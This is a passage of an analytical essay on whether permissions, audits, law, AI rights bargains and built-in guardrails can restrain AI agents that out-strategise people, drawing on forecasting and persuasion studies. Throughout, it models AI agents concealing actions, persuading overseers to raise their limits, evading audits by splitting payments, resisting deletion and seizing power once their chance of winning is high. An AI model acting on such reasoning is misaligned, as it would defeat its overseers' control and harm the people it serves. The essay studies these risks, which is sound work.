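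He also thinks defenders should put more effort into detecting attacks than into making models refuse to help with them. If a model wrongly agrees to 5% of harmful requests, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor instead catches 5% of harmful requests, someone who makes 50 has about an 8% chance of escaping notice. Both figures assume independent attempts. A patient attacker could improve its odds by asking for less.

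Barak's defence needs more alignment than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because his defenders are themselves superintelligent AI systems that have to work for the people they defend. He asks only that a system comply reliably and reasonably with written rules, not that it love humanity. But he says nobody yet knows how to achieve such compliance when the stakes are high, and he doesn't expect the problem to solve itself. If most strong systems turned out to be unreliable, adding more of them would not improve the balance.

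### How a weak checker can catch a strong one

Some checks work even when the checker is far weaker than the system it checks. For example, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether someone has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) correctly.

Suppose a company has 1,000 branches and buys 1,000 products, each available from any of 1,000 suppliers. One table shows how much of each product each branch needs, and another shows what each supplier charges for each product. The company asks an AI agent for a third table, showing what each branch would pay each supplier if it bought everything there. This is a matrix multiplication. Each of the million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, so the standard method takes a billion.

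An auditor can check the agent's table without redoing the work:

1. Toss a coin for each supplier and select those that come up heads.
2. For each product, add up the prices that the selected suppliers charge.
3. For each branch, multiply these combined prices by the quantities it needs and add up the results. This gives what the branch's entries for the selected suppliers should come to.
4. Add up the agent's own entries for the same branch and suppliers, and compare the two totals.

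If the auditor treats heads as 1 and tails as 0 and multiplies throughout, steps 2, 3 and 4 each take a million multiplications, or about 3 million in all. Addition alone would be enough for steps 2 and 4. If the agent's table is correct, the totals match for every branch. If a single entry is wrong, the auditor catches it whenever the coin for that entry's supplier comes up heads, which is half the time.

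Several wrong entries might cancel each other out, but they can't push the agent's chance of escaping detection above one half. For any wrong entry, once the coins for all the other suppliers have landed, including this last supplier changes the gap between the branch's two totals by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both with the supplier and without it, so at least one of the two ways the coin could land exposes the agent.

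Twenty independent checks let a wrong table through with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of redoing the calculation. The guarantee holds however clever the agent is, provided it must hand over its table before the auditor tosses the coins and cannot tamper with the tosses. An agent that could predict the tosses could easily design errors that cancel out, so the auditor still has to keep the tosses secret until the agent hands over the table.

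The method works because the company's request has an exact meaning and the auditor already holds the two original tables. It can't show whether the prices in those tables are genuine, or whether the branches need the goods. There is also no similar test for an instruction such as "negotiate a good contract with our main supplier". The right answer depends on what the supplier would have accepted and what will happen over the life of the contract, so nobody can specify how it relates to known numbers. If the agent has already signed, finding a mistake doesn't undo the contract.

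A firm could therefore give a superhuman system great freedom in how it solves exact problems but very little freedom to act on its conclusions. This would be useful, since a lot of mathematics, engineering and software consists of claims that somebody can test. But it would leave out much of the work companies buy agents to do.

### Why people might hand over the power

The limits in these proposals hold only as long as people are willing to keep them, and competition gives people reasons not to. Suppose the payments agent saves the firm $100,000 a year if an employee approves its larger payments, and $150,000 if nobody does. Removing the approvals adds a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost the firm $10 million. That is an expected cost of $10,000 a year, so the firm still gains $40,000 a year by removing them. If the same disaster would cost other people $1 billion, their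 expected loss is $1 million a year, but that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this pattern. They describe races to the bottom on safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, which ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. They expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense in most cases, and they point out that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But they also discuss social media, where social problems are much harder to trace to a news feed than a crash is to a car. Regulators were slow to act, and researchers still argue about how much harm the companies' algorithms have done.

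An agent that conceals what it does would presumably be more like the news feed. Markets punish failures that customers can see, so they would weed out clumsy agents quickly and might reward one that only appeared to work well. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Armed forces may be under more pressure than anyone to give AI systems fast, direct control.

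Persuasion creates a different problem, because a persuasive agent may get its limits raised without breaking any. The payments agent might save the firm $2 million over three years, then suggest in its annual report that raising its limit to $50,000 would save even more, and it might be right. The manager who agrees has the authority to raise the limit, the bank carries out the instruction, and the log records everything accurately. Least privilege limits an agent to the privileges it needs, but somebody has to decide what those are, and that person may be relying on the agent's account of its own work.

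Drexler's separation of advice from decisions has the same difficulty. He suggests that a leader short of time could choose quickly from a menu of excellent options. Whoever writes the menu then has much of the power, even if a person always chooses. Drexler thinks developers can train advisers that don't try to influence which option people pick, but he acknowledges that competition for customers might favour systems whose proposals are perversely attractive.

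A firm can make it harder for an agent to persuade people to raise its limit. It could let only its board raise the limit, require the board to hear first from an auditor who has never dealt with the agent, and impose a month's delay. A regulator could set a ceiling that the board can't change. Each step means the agent has to persuade more people, some of whom it can't contact. Companies already use these ordinary controls to restrain persuasive executives. The controls still depend on the agent being unable to persuade enough of those people, directly or through others, and on rival AI systems not helping it.

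Narayanan and Kapoor, Drexler and Barak can all accept AI systems that are much more capable than people, but each of them still has to deny that such systems will gain a superior position. Narayanan and Kapoor have to deny that any system will acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe. Drexler and Barak can tolerate somewhat more power in a hostile system, provided that enough others oppose it rather than join it. None of the three explains how people could use permissions and audits to regain control if a system did acquire that much power or if the others joined it.

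Their case therefore still holds if AI agents become better strategists than us, provided the agents never turn that skill into power or allies. People can inspect that condition, which gives it a practical advantage over a forecast about capability. A firm that can't measure how good its agent is at strategy can still read the list of what the agent is allowed to do and see whether the list is getting longer.

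## Conceding superior agents and relying on law and bargains

A list of permissions helps only while people are the ones who grant them. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that with good enough laws, people could still live well even if AI systems had most of the power as well as most of the skill.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) describes asking his students what sort of robots they would like in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. The experts at a workshop he attended were happier with capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. He says someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without fearing for their life or property, rather than one full of stupid and sickly people or one chosen by its answers to a survey of values. If robots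 get what they want mainly through trade that both sides accept, people needn't care much what the robots want.

Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares people in that position to retirees choosing a country, who mostly need the locals to respect their property. He expects this to work if robots use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves. Robots that rely on secure property rights among themselves would presumably hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans.

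But powerful groups have often enjoyed secure property while taking it from others. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition had the same reason to leave people's property alone that Hanson's robots would have, but took it anyway.

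Law is also a second-best hope. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, points out that trading with the world economy is worth much less than having a world economy devoted to pleasing you. Hanson's position therefore makes most sense if good law is easier to get than AIs with good values.

### Agency rents

Ten years later, Hanson (2019) made a more technical argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets, gradually gain influence, and leave people unable to steer society. Hanson argued that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation.

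Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Principal-agent theory covers cases where the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does. Legal scholars use the theory too. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats it, together with the common law of agency, as a robust framework for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

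Suppose a firm hires someone to negotiate with its main supplier. Doing the job properly costs the negotiator $300 worth of effort and produces a good contract 90% of the time. If the negotiator coasts, the supplier offers a good contract anyway 60% of the time. The firm sees the contract but not the effort, and it can't fine the negotiator for a bad result, so it offers a bonus b for a good one. Making the effort is worthwhile for the negotiator if

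0.9b − 300 ≥ 0.6b

which means a bonus of at least $1,000. The negotiator then earns $900 on average for $300 worth of effort. The other $600 is an agency rent, the amount an agent can extract because the principal cannot fully observe it. A firm that could watch the negotiator at work would pay only $300. The rent also shrinks if results reveal more. If coasting produced a good contract only 30% of the time, a $500 bonus would be enough and the rent would be $150.

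Hanson lists factors that economists have found make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily, but greater intelligence isn't among them. Most models already assume that the agent reasons perfectly, and they still tend to predict modest rents. The negotiator in the example calculates without error, so greater intelligence would add nothing. Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, and thinks anyone who predicts ruin should explain why AI is so different.

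### What economists have not modelled

Hanson claims that cleverer agents cause no more trouble "all else equal", but all else probably wouldn't be equal for a better strategist. Suppose a cleverer negotiator can make a bad contract look good, so that coasting now earns the bonus 85% of the time. The bonus then has to rise to $6,000, and the rent rises from $600 to $5,100. If coasting worked 90% of the time, no bonus would be large enough. The negotiator's intelligence matters because it changes what the firm can observe.

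In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson report that, after a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and that a court will enforce any lawful contract perfectly. An agent in such a model can't surprise its principal or defeat the court, so we can learn little from the modest rents about agents that could. In one of the rare exceptions, an employer loses out because it doesn't know that a worker can inflate short-term results at the firm's expense, but this result follows almost directly from assuming that the employer doesn't know.

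Hanson objected that he had only made a claim about the burden of proof, and that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory. That is fair, but economists have barely studied the case in dispute, so their work does little to support either side.

Stuart Armstrong also replied to Hanson. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, he argues that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would soon stop using agents whose contracts they couldn't enforce. That assumes people would notice the breaches, which is doubtful if the agents are good at concealment.

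Readers of Armstrong's reply discussed Hanson's example of a child monarch by citing rulers whom advisers had deposed as children, but one pointed out that advisers have also overthrown many adult emperors. A historian would have to compare the rates at which child and adult rulers were deposed to learn anything about the effect of the gap in ability. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a child's regent usually had equally able rivals at court who wanted the job.

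Christiano's answer is the strongest objection to Hanson's argument. He told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, save them, and eventually have more influence over the future than people do. Principal-agent theory measures how much an agent can extract but doesn't cover what the agent does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson note that if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, the murder doesn't count as an agency rent. Hanson could therefore be right about rents and people could still lose control.

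### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change what AI systems would gain by turning on people. They expect existing law to make conflict more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may shut it down or retrain it, and has good reason to if the system's goals differ from the developer's. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment won't help, because it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment.

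They model this as a prisoner's dilemma with two players, humans and AIs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down is too fragile a remedy. People would still make the system work for them, but would treat it a little better. The system will accept this only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and people will prefer it to leaving the system alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000, and dividing that amount can satisfy both. If the attack were worth 3,999, no division would work. People might also take the right away later, since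 honouring it costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Companies already have these rights, though they are not human and not always well-meaning. An agreement never to attack would be worthless, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to sue in. But a court could enforce small deals, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

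The model's treatment of discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones, seems doubtful. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would generally just require more deals. With their numbers, more deals would not always be enough. If each deal is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. They stress that the figures are illustrative, and bigger deals would solve the problem, but a very impatient system might still prefer to attack.

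Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The more lasting trade is worth, the less confident a side needs to be that the other will trade. If it is worth 6,000 to each side, trading makes sense only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade too. At 14,000, the threshold falls to 10%.

The third problem is probably the most serious. In the model, an attacker seizes what exists today and the game ends, while traders go on creating wealth. But an AI system that won could also go on creating wealth, using everything it had seized. Trade would then be better for the system only if people's cooperation added more than it could gain by taking their resources.

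### How much superiority the bargain can survive

A simpler model, which is not Salib and Goldstein's and uses invented numbers, shows how the bargain depends on relative strength. An AI system gains 100 if it wins a conflict and loses 100 if it is defeated. Fighting costs it 10 either way, and peaceful trade is worth 40. If p is its chance of winning, conflict is worth

100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 = 200p − 110

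Trade is better as long as this is less than 40, which means as long as p is below 0.75.

The same formula shows why Salib and Goldstein worry about present law. A system that expects its owner to delete it gets −100 if it does nothing, so it does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. If people left it alone but didn't trade with it, the threshold would be 55%. Trade raises it to 75%. In this example, legal rights make peace attractive even to a system that would win a fight more often than not, which is much more than a spending limit could do.

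The bargain fails when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9, conflict is worth 70 and trade is still worth only 40. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a limit like this. They divide AI systems into low-power ones, which people can reliably control, high-power ones, which could reliably overpower humanity, and a wide band of moderate-power ones. Their proposal is for the moderate band. They say high-power systems may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

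They also argue that, because of comparative advantage, a system could be far more capable than people without being high-power in this sense. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing them herself. Similarly, an AI system short of specialised chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, and save its chips for something it valued more. This could continue however clever the system became.

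It depends on what the system is short of, though. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also explains why a system would want people to work, but not why it would pay them. Carlier and Davidson ask why an AI that the police and army couldn't restrain would not coerce people, or copy itself to do the job.

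In the simple model, even a system that was certain to win would do better by trading than by fighting if trade were worth more than 90 to it. So if trading with free people is worth nearly as much to the system as owning everything they have, the bargain holds however likely the system is to win. Otherwise, it holds only while the system's chance of winning stays below some level. Rival AI systems could help to keep it there if they sided with people.

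Trade could also raise that chance by making the system richer. If p went from 0.5 to 0.9, trade would have to grow from 40 to more than 70 to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, and that the rights they propose should on balance make people safer where those rights make any difference. They also point out that courts can fine AI systems once the systems have property. This adds a sanction that matters to the agent to the deterrence formula, but it doesn't stop the agent from disabling the court.

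### Agents built to obey the law

A bargain has to offer the agent a reason to obey the law. Some lawyers would prefer agents that obey it without being offered a reason. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers. It proposes that developers design such agents to obey the law.

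In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe defined law-following as rigorous compliance with a defined set of human rules, as if they applied to the AI as they do to a person. The system would comply even against its principal's wishes, so the payments agent would refuse a director's instruction to bribe an official. This would be useful long before any AI system became a superior strategist. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will disobey unlawful instructions before giving those agents any of the state's power.

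Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's central innovation is giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Salib and Goldstein would expect such duties to achieve little, since an agent with no rights has nothing a court can take away. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that their agent doesn't obey out of fear. But if the design failed, the agent would have duties it didn't care about and no stake in the system that imposed them.

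Law is at least a clearer target than human values, because legislators have written it down and courts have spent centuries settling what it means. O'Keefe would bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. His proposal also covers only a chosen set of laws, so developers would not have to teach an agent every minor regulation. A commenter objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be so, but developers would first have to build such an AI.

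Getting an AI to pursue a goal can be hard even when the goal is clear. A critic of a related proposal, *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, replied that an AI will probably understand what people want, and that the difficulty lies in getting it to care. A skilled fraudster, for example, may know the law of fraud better than most solicitors and still break it.

An agent trained to obey the law might learn only to avoid getting caught. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this kind of training failure with a simple computer game. Researchers trained an AI system to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, which were now useless. It had learned to seek something that had only accompanied success in training.

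O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". Project Syndicate's *Can AI Learn to Obey the Law?* leaves it to "the engineers" to work out whether developers can build law into AI models. That is a reasonable division of labour for lawyers, but it leaves the engineers with a large part of the alignment problem.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun doubts that intelligence brings an urge to dominate, and he would build obedience in more directly. In his design, objective-driven AI, a system predicts the outcome of each possible plan, scores the outcomes, and carries out the plan with the best score. The scoring includes guardrails that penalise dangerous plans or rule them out, and the system can't change these guardrails.

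Guardrails of LeCun's kind have an advantage over external constraints. A system that wants something an external constraint blocks has a reason to look for gaps, whereas these guardrails are part of what the system is trying to achieve. If they worked, a more capable system would be better at respecting them. According to Carlier and Davidson, LeCun thinks that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective".

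Simple terms can miss a lot. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI system learned to steer a boat in a video game that rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. It never finished the race, because it could score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same balloons repeatedly. Once its developers saw the problem, they could add a term for finishing. Engineers normally improve designs this way, but it works only if they notice the mistake and the mistake does no lasting harm. Carlier and Davidson cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a machine that is asked to reverse ocean acidification and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

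Better planning can also make an imperfect guardrail less safe. Suppose a guardrail fails to recognise one harmful plan in 10,000. A system that considers 100 harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that would get through. A system that considers a million will find about 100, and if any of them scores higher than every harmless plan, the system will carry out a harmful one. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile, because it simply picks the plan with the highest score that the guardrail allows.

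Law-following agents and built-in guardrails could both work even if AI systems were much better strategists than people, but only if developers can reliably give a system the right disposition and confirm that they have done so. Courts and auditors would not need to out-think such a system. Until developers can do this, overseers would be testing a system that might be able to fool them, which is also a problem for staged adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that control can work without alignment, but both of these designs need alignment first. The law is, however, a narrower goal than the whole of human values.

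### Laws that people keep willingly

Someone who favours law-following AI could reply that human law works the same way. The police can't watch everyone, and most people don't rob their neighbours even when they could get away with it. Hanson points out that societies try to raise law-abiding children. If ordinary precedent includes upbringing as well as police and courts, an AI system that obeys the law because of its training could fit that precedent.

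This reply has considerable merit, but a state that relies on willing obedience also has force in reserve for the minority who won't obey, and it can use that force because the minority is weak. It would have no such reserve against an agent that could defeat the police. The state also knows roughly what its citizens are like from long experience of governing them, while a developer has only a few months of tests to learn what a new model is like.

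Lawbreakers are also usually a minority because people differ from one another. In a city of 100,000 adults, 1% might be willing to rob a bank if they saw the chance. The police have to deal with about 1,000 potential robbers, most of whom don't know each other. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI agent and is 99% sure that its training has made the agent law-abiding. The expected number of potential robbers is still 1,000. But if the copies all behave alike, there is a 99% chance that there are none and a 1% chance that there are 100,000.

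## Whether AI is gaining a strategic edge over people who have AI

A 1% chance of 100,000 robbers would be less alarming if the police had AI systems as good as the robbers. Most arguments for ordinary controls rely at some point on overseers having such help. Researchers have tested AI systems against people at forecasting and persuasion, the two skills Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about. But most of the findings concern people working without AI, whereas the dependence claim is about overseers who have it.

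### Forecasting contests

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predict events over about four months, such as whether an American state or EU country will restrict building data centres, or what Brent crude will cost. AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. An AI system from the forecasting company Preseen had come third in the spring Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

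Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This is quite good news for overseers, because a small firm's auditor could also afford a forecaster of that standard.

The Cup is a loose comparison, though, because the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and some may use AI. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, describes such placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competition.

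Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best AI systems ("bots"). It combines each team's forecasts into one, for example by taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which the two teams have competed. A negative score means the Pros did better.

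| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, one point is roughly a 1% difference between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. If the Pros gave 70% to an event that then happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 would mean 69.8%.

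A gap that small could easily be luck. The teams shared 99 questions in the spring, and Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score. If the Pros' true lead was 1.25 points and scores varied as much on other questions, confirming that lead would take about 830 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average was close to even.

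Individual Pros still did well. In the summer, four of them beat every bot and six finished in the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

### How strong was the human side?

The Metaculus contest is a fairly good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trained teams of human forecasters, although many of its questions are about business or technology, and a median forecast is not the same as one a team reaches by arguing. The Pros did about as well as the autonomous systems. According to Telling the Future, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did too, the contest compared autonomous systems with experts who have AI. If they didn't, their result is more impressive because they had no help from AI.

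The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and its human side is weaker. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters, but if it were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least that far behind 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with parity, but also with the systems being slightly worse.

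The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is a good one, since Narayanan and Kapoor had teams in mind.

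Some of the parity may also come from shared information. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and two forecasters who start from the same good price will get similar scores whatever their skill. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the scores of 527 forecasters and found that none had beaten the market price after he corrected for the number tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

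Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is elections, where human forecasters recently did better than a prediction market. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters would have led either way. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave him 43%. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and Good Judgment didn't include an AI system in the comparison.

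When Narayanan and Kapoor made their forecasting prediction in April 2025, the Pros were well ahead of the bots. The prediction has held so far, but the two groups are now nearly level. If people are close to the limit of what anyone could forecast, the bots should catch up and then stop, whereas if the limit is much higher, they should pass the Pros and keep improving. Two nearly level seasons aren't enough to tell which is true, particularly since the change between them (about one point) was well within the range of chance. If the Pros are still level in 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case, even if the Pros have kept up only by using AI themselves.

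Some AI forecasters have made money, which is closer to strategy than doing well in a tournament. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler who staked everything on even bets would have to win about 16 in a row to do that, a 1 in 65,536 chance. But the return drew attention because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people hear much less about the systems that lost money. FutureSearch has gained 6% on $100,000 since June, which is more believable because it is more modest. Neither result shows an advantage over people with AI, because nobody knows who was on the other side of the bets.

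### Forecasts that depend on what the forecaster does

A strategist needs conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. The payments agent needs to predict whether the auditor will sample a given invoice, and also whether the auditor will look more closely if the agent splits that invoice into five. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses the term "conditional" for questions of this form, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash.

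When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the idea. Experts interviewed by Astral Codex Ten expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average clever person.

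Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Suppose that firms which split their payments face more audits. Splitting might attract auditors, or badly run firms might both split payments and attract auditors. An AI agent would have a reason to avoid splitting only in the first case. It needs to forecast the effect of its own action, and researchers have barely begun to measure how well AI systems do that. They also don't know how well AI systems forecast events several years away, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

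### Persuading strangers

The evidence on persuasion shows a clear AI lead over people, but those people couldn't use AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results.

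In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes in most of the experiments. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. For each kind of human persuader, the table shows how many points further they moved people than the control chat did, and how many points further AI moved people than they did.

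| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI systems and see what AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they still trailed the AI systems by 4.1 points, and their 1.0-point improvement could have been chance.

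When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Normally the systems replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

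This suggests an ordinary control. The payments firm could limit its agent to one request of 50 words and make it wait a minute and a half before adding anything. That would remove the advantage the experiments found, without anybody having to out-argue the agent. The agent would still be persuasive, since the coached debaters still moved people by almost ten points. Another drawback is that some honest requests need more than 50 words.

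### Donations and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6p more per person and the AI system raised 21.3p more, a little over three times as much. The 14.7p difference between them has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p.

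The experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because it doesn't meet their condition that people act against their own self-interest. They had already discounted charitable giving as a test, and giving up some of a £1 bonus to help children does the giver little harm. The policy conversations took only participants' time. A proper test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers would have to try to talk people into something bad for them.

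The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. This should reassure anyone worried about AI permanently changing voters' views, but it is less reassuring for the payments firm, because an approver only has to stay persuaded until the payment goes through.

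More important for oversight, participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's writing that was inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). An employee who reads an agent's explanation of an invoice might be no better at noticing false claims, though they could ask for the delivery note to check it.

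In these experiments, neither the human persuaders nor the people being persuaded had help from AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders couldn't use AI-written text, which was sensible for their purpose. A debater allowed to paste in an AI system's replies could presumably match it, just as anybody can match a chess program by playing its moves. For an overseer, it would be more useful to test giving AI help to the people being persuaded. If each of them had had a second AI system checking the 37 claims as they arrived, AI's lead might have shrunk or disappeared, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

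### Long tasks, networks and research

Strategy requires carrying out long plans as well as forecasting and persuading. METR, a research organisation, mainly estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. The estimate therefore doesn't show how far above 16 hours the system's limit might be.

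These task horizons measure AI systems by how long the tasks take a person, so they don't show how an AI system compares with a person using AI. The tasks also lack an opponent. Even in a 16-hour programming job, nobody is trying to make the system fail and changing plans in response to what it does.

Network attacks are closer to a contest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. One version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and another then completed it in 6 of 10. If failing any single step ended an attempt, a 60% success rate would require getting each step right about 98.4% of the time. That is far above the 90% per step that made Barak and Edelman's worry about long tasks look so serious. But ten attempts each are too few to show that the second version was better, because two equally good versions would produce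 a difference at least that large in its favour about 18% of the time. A success rate on a fixed simulation also doesn't show how the model would do against a security team with equally good AI.

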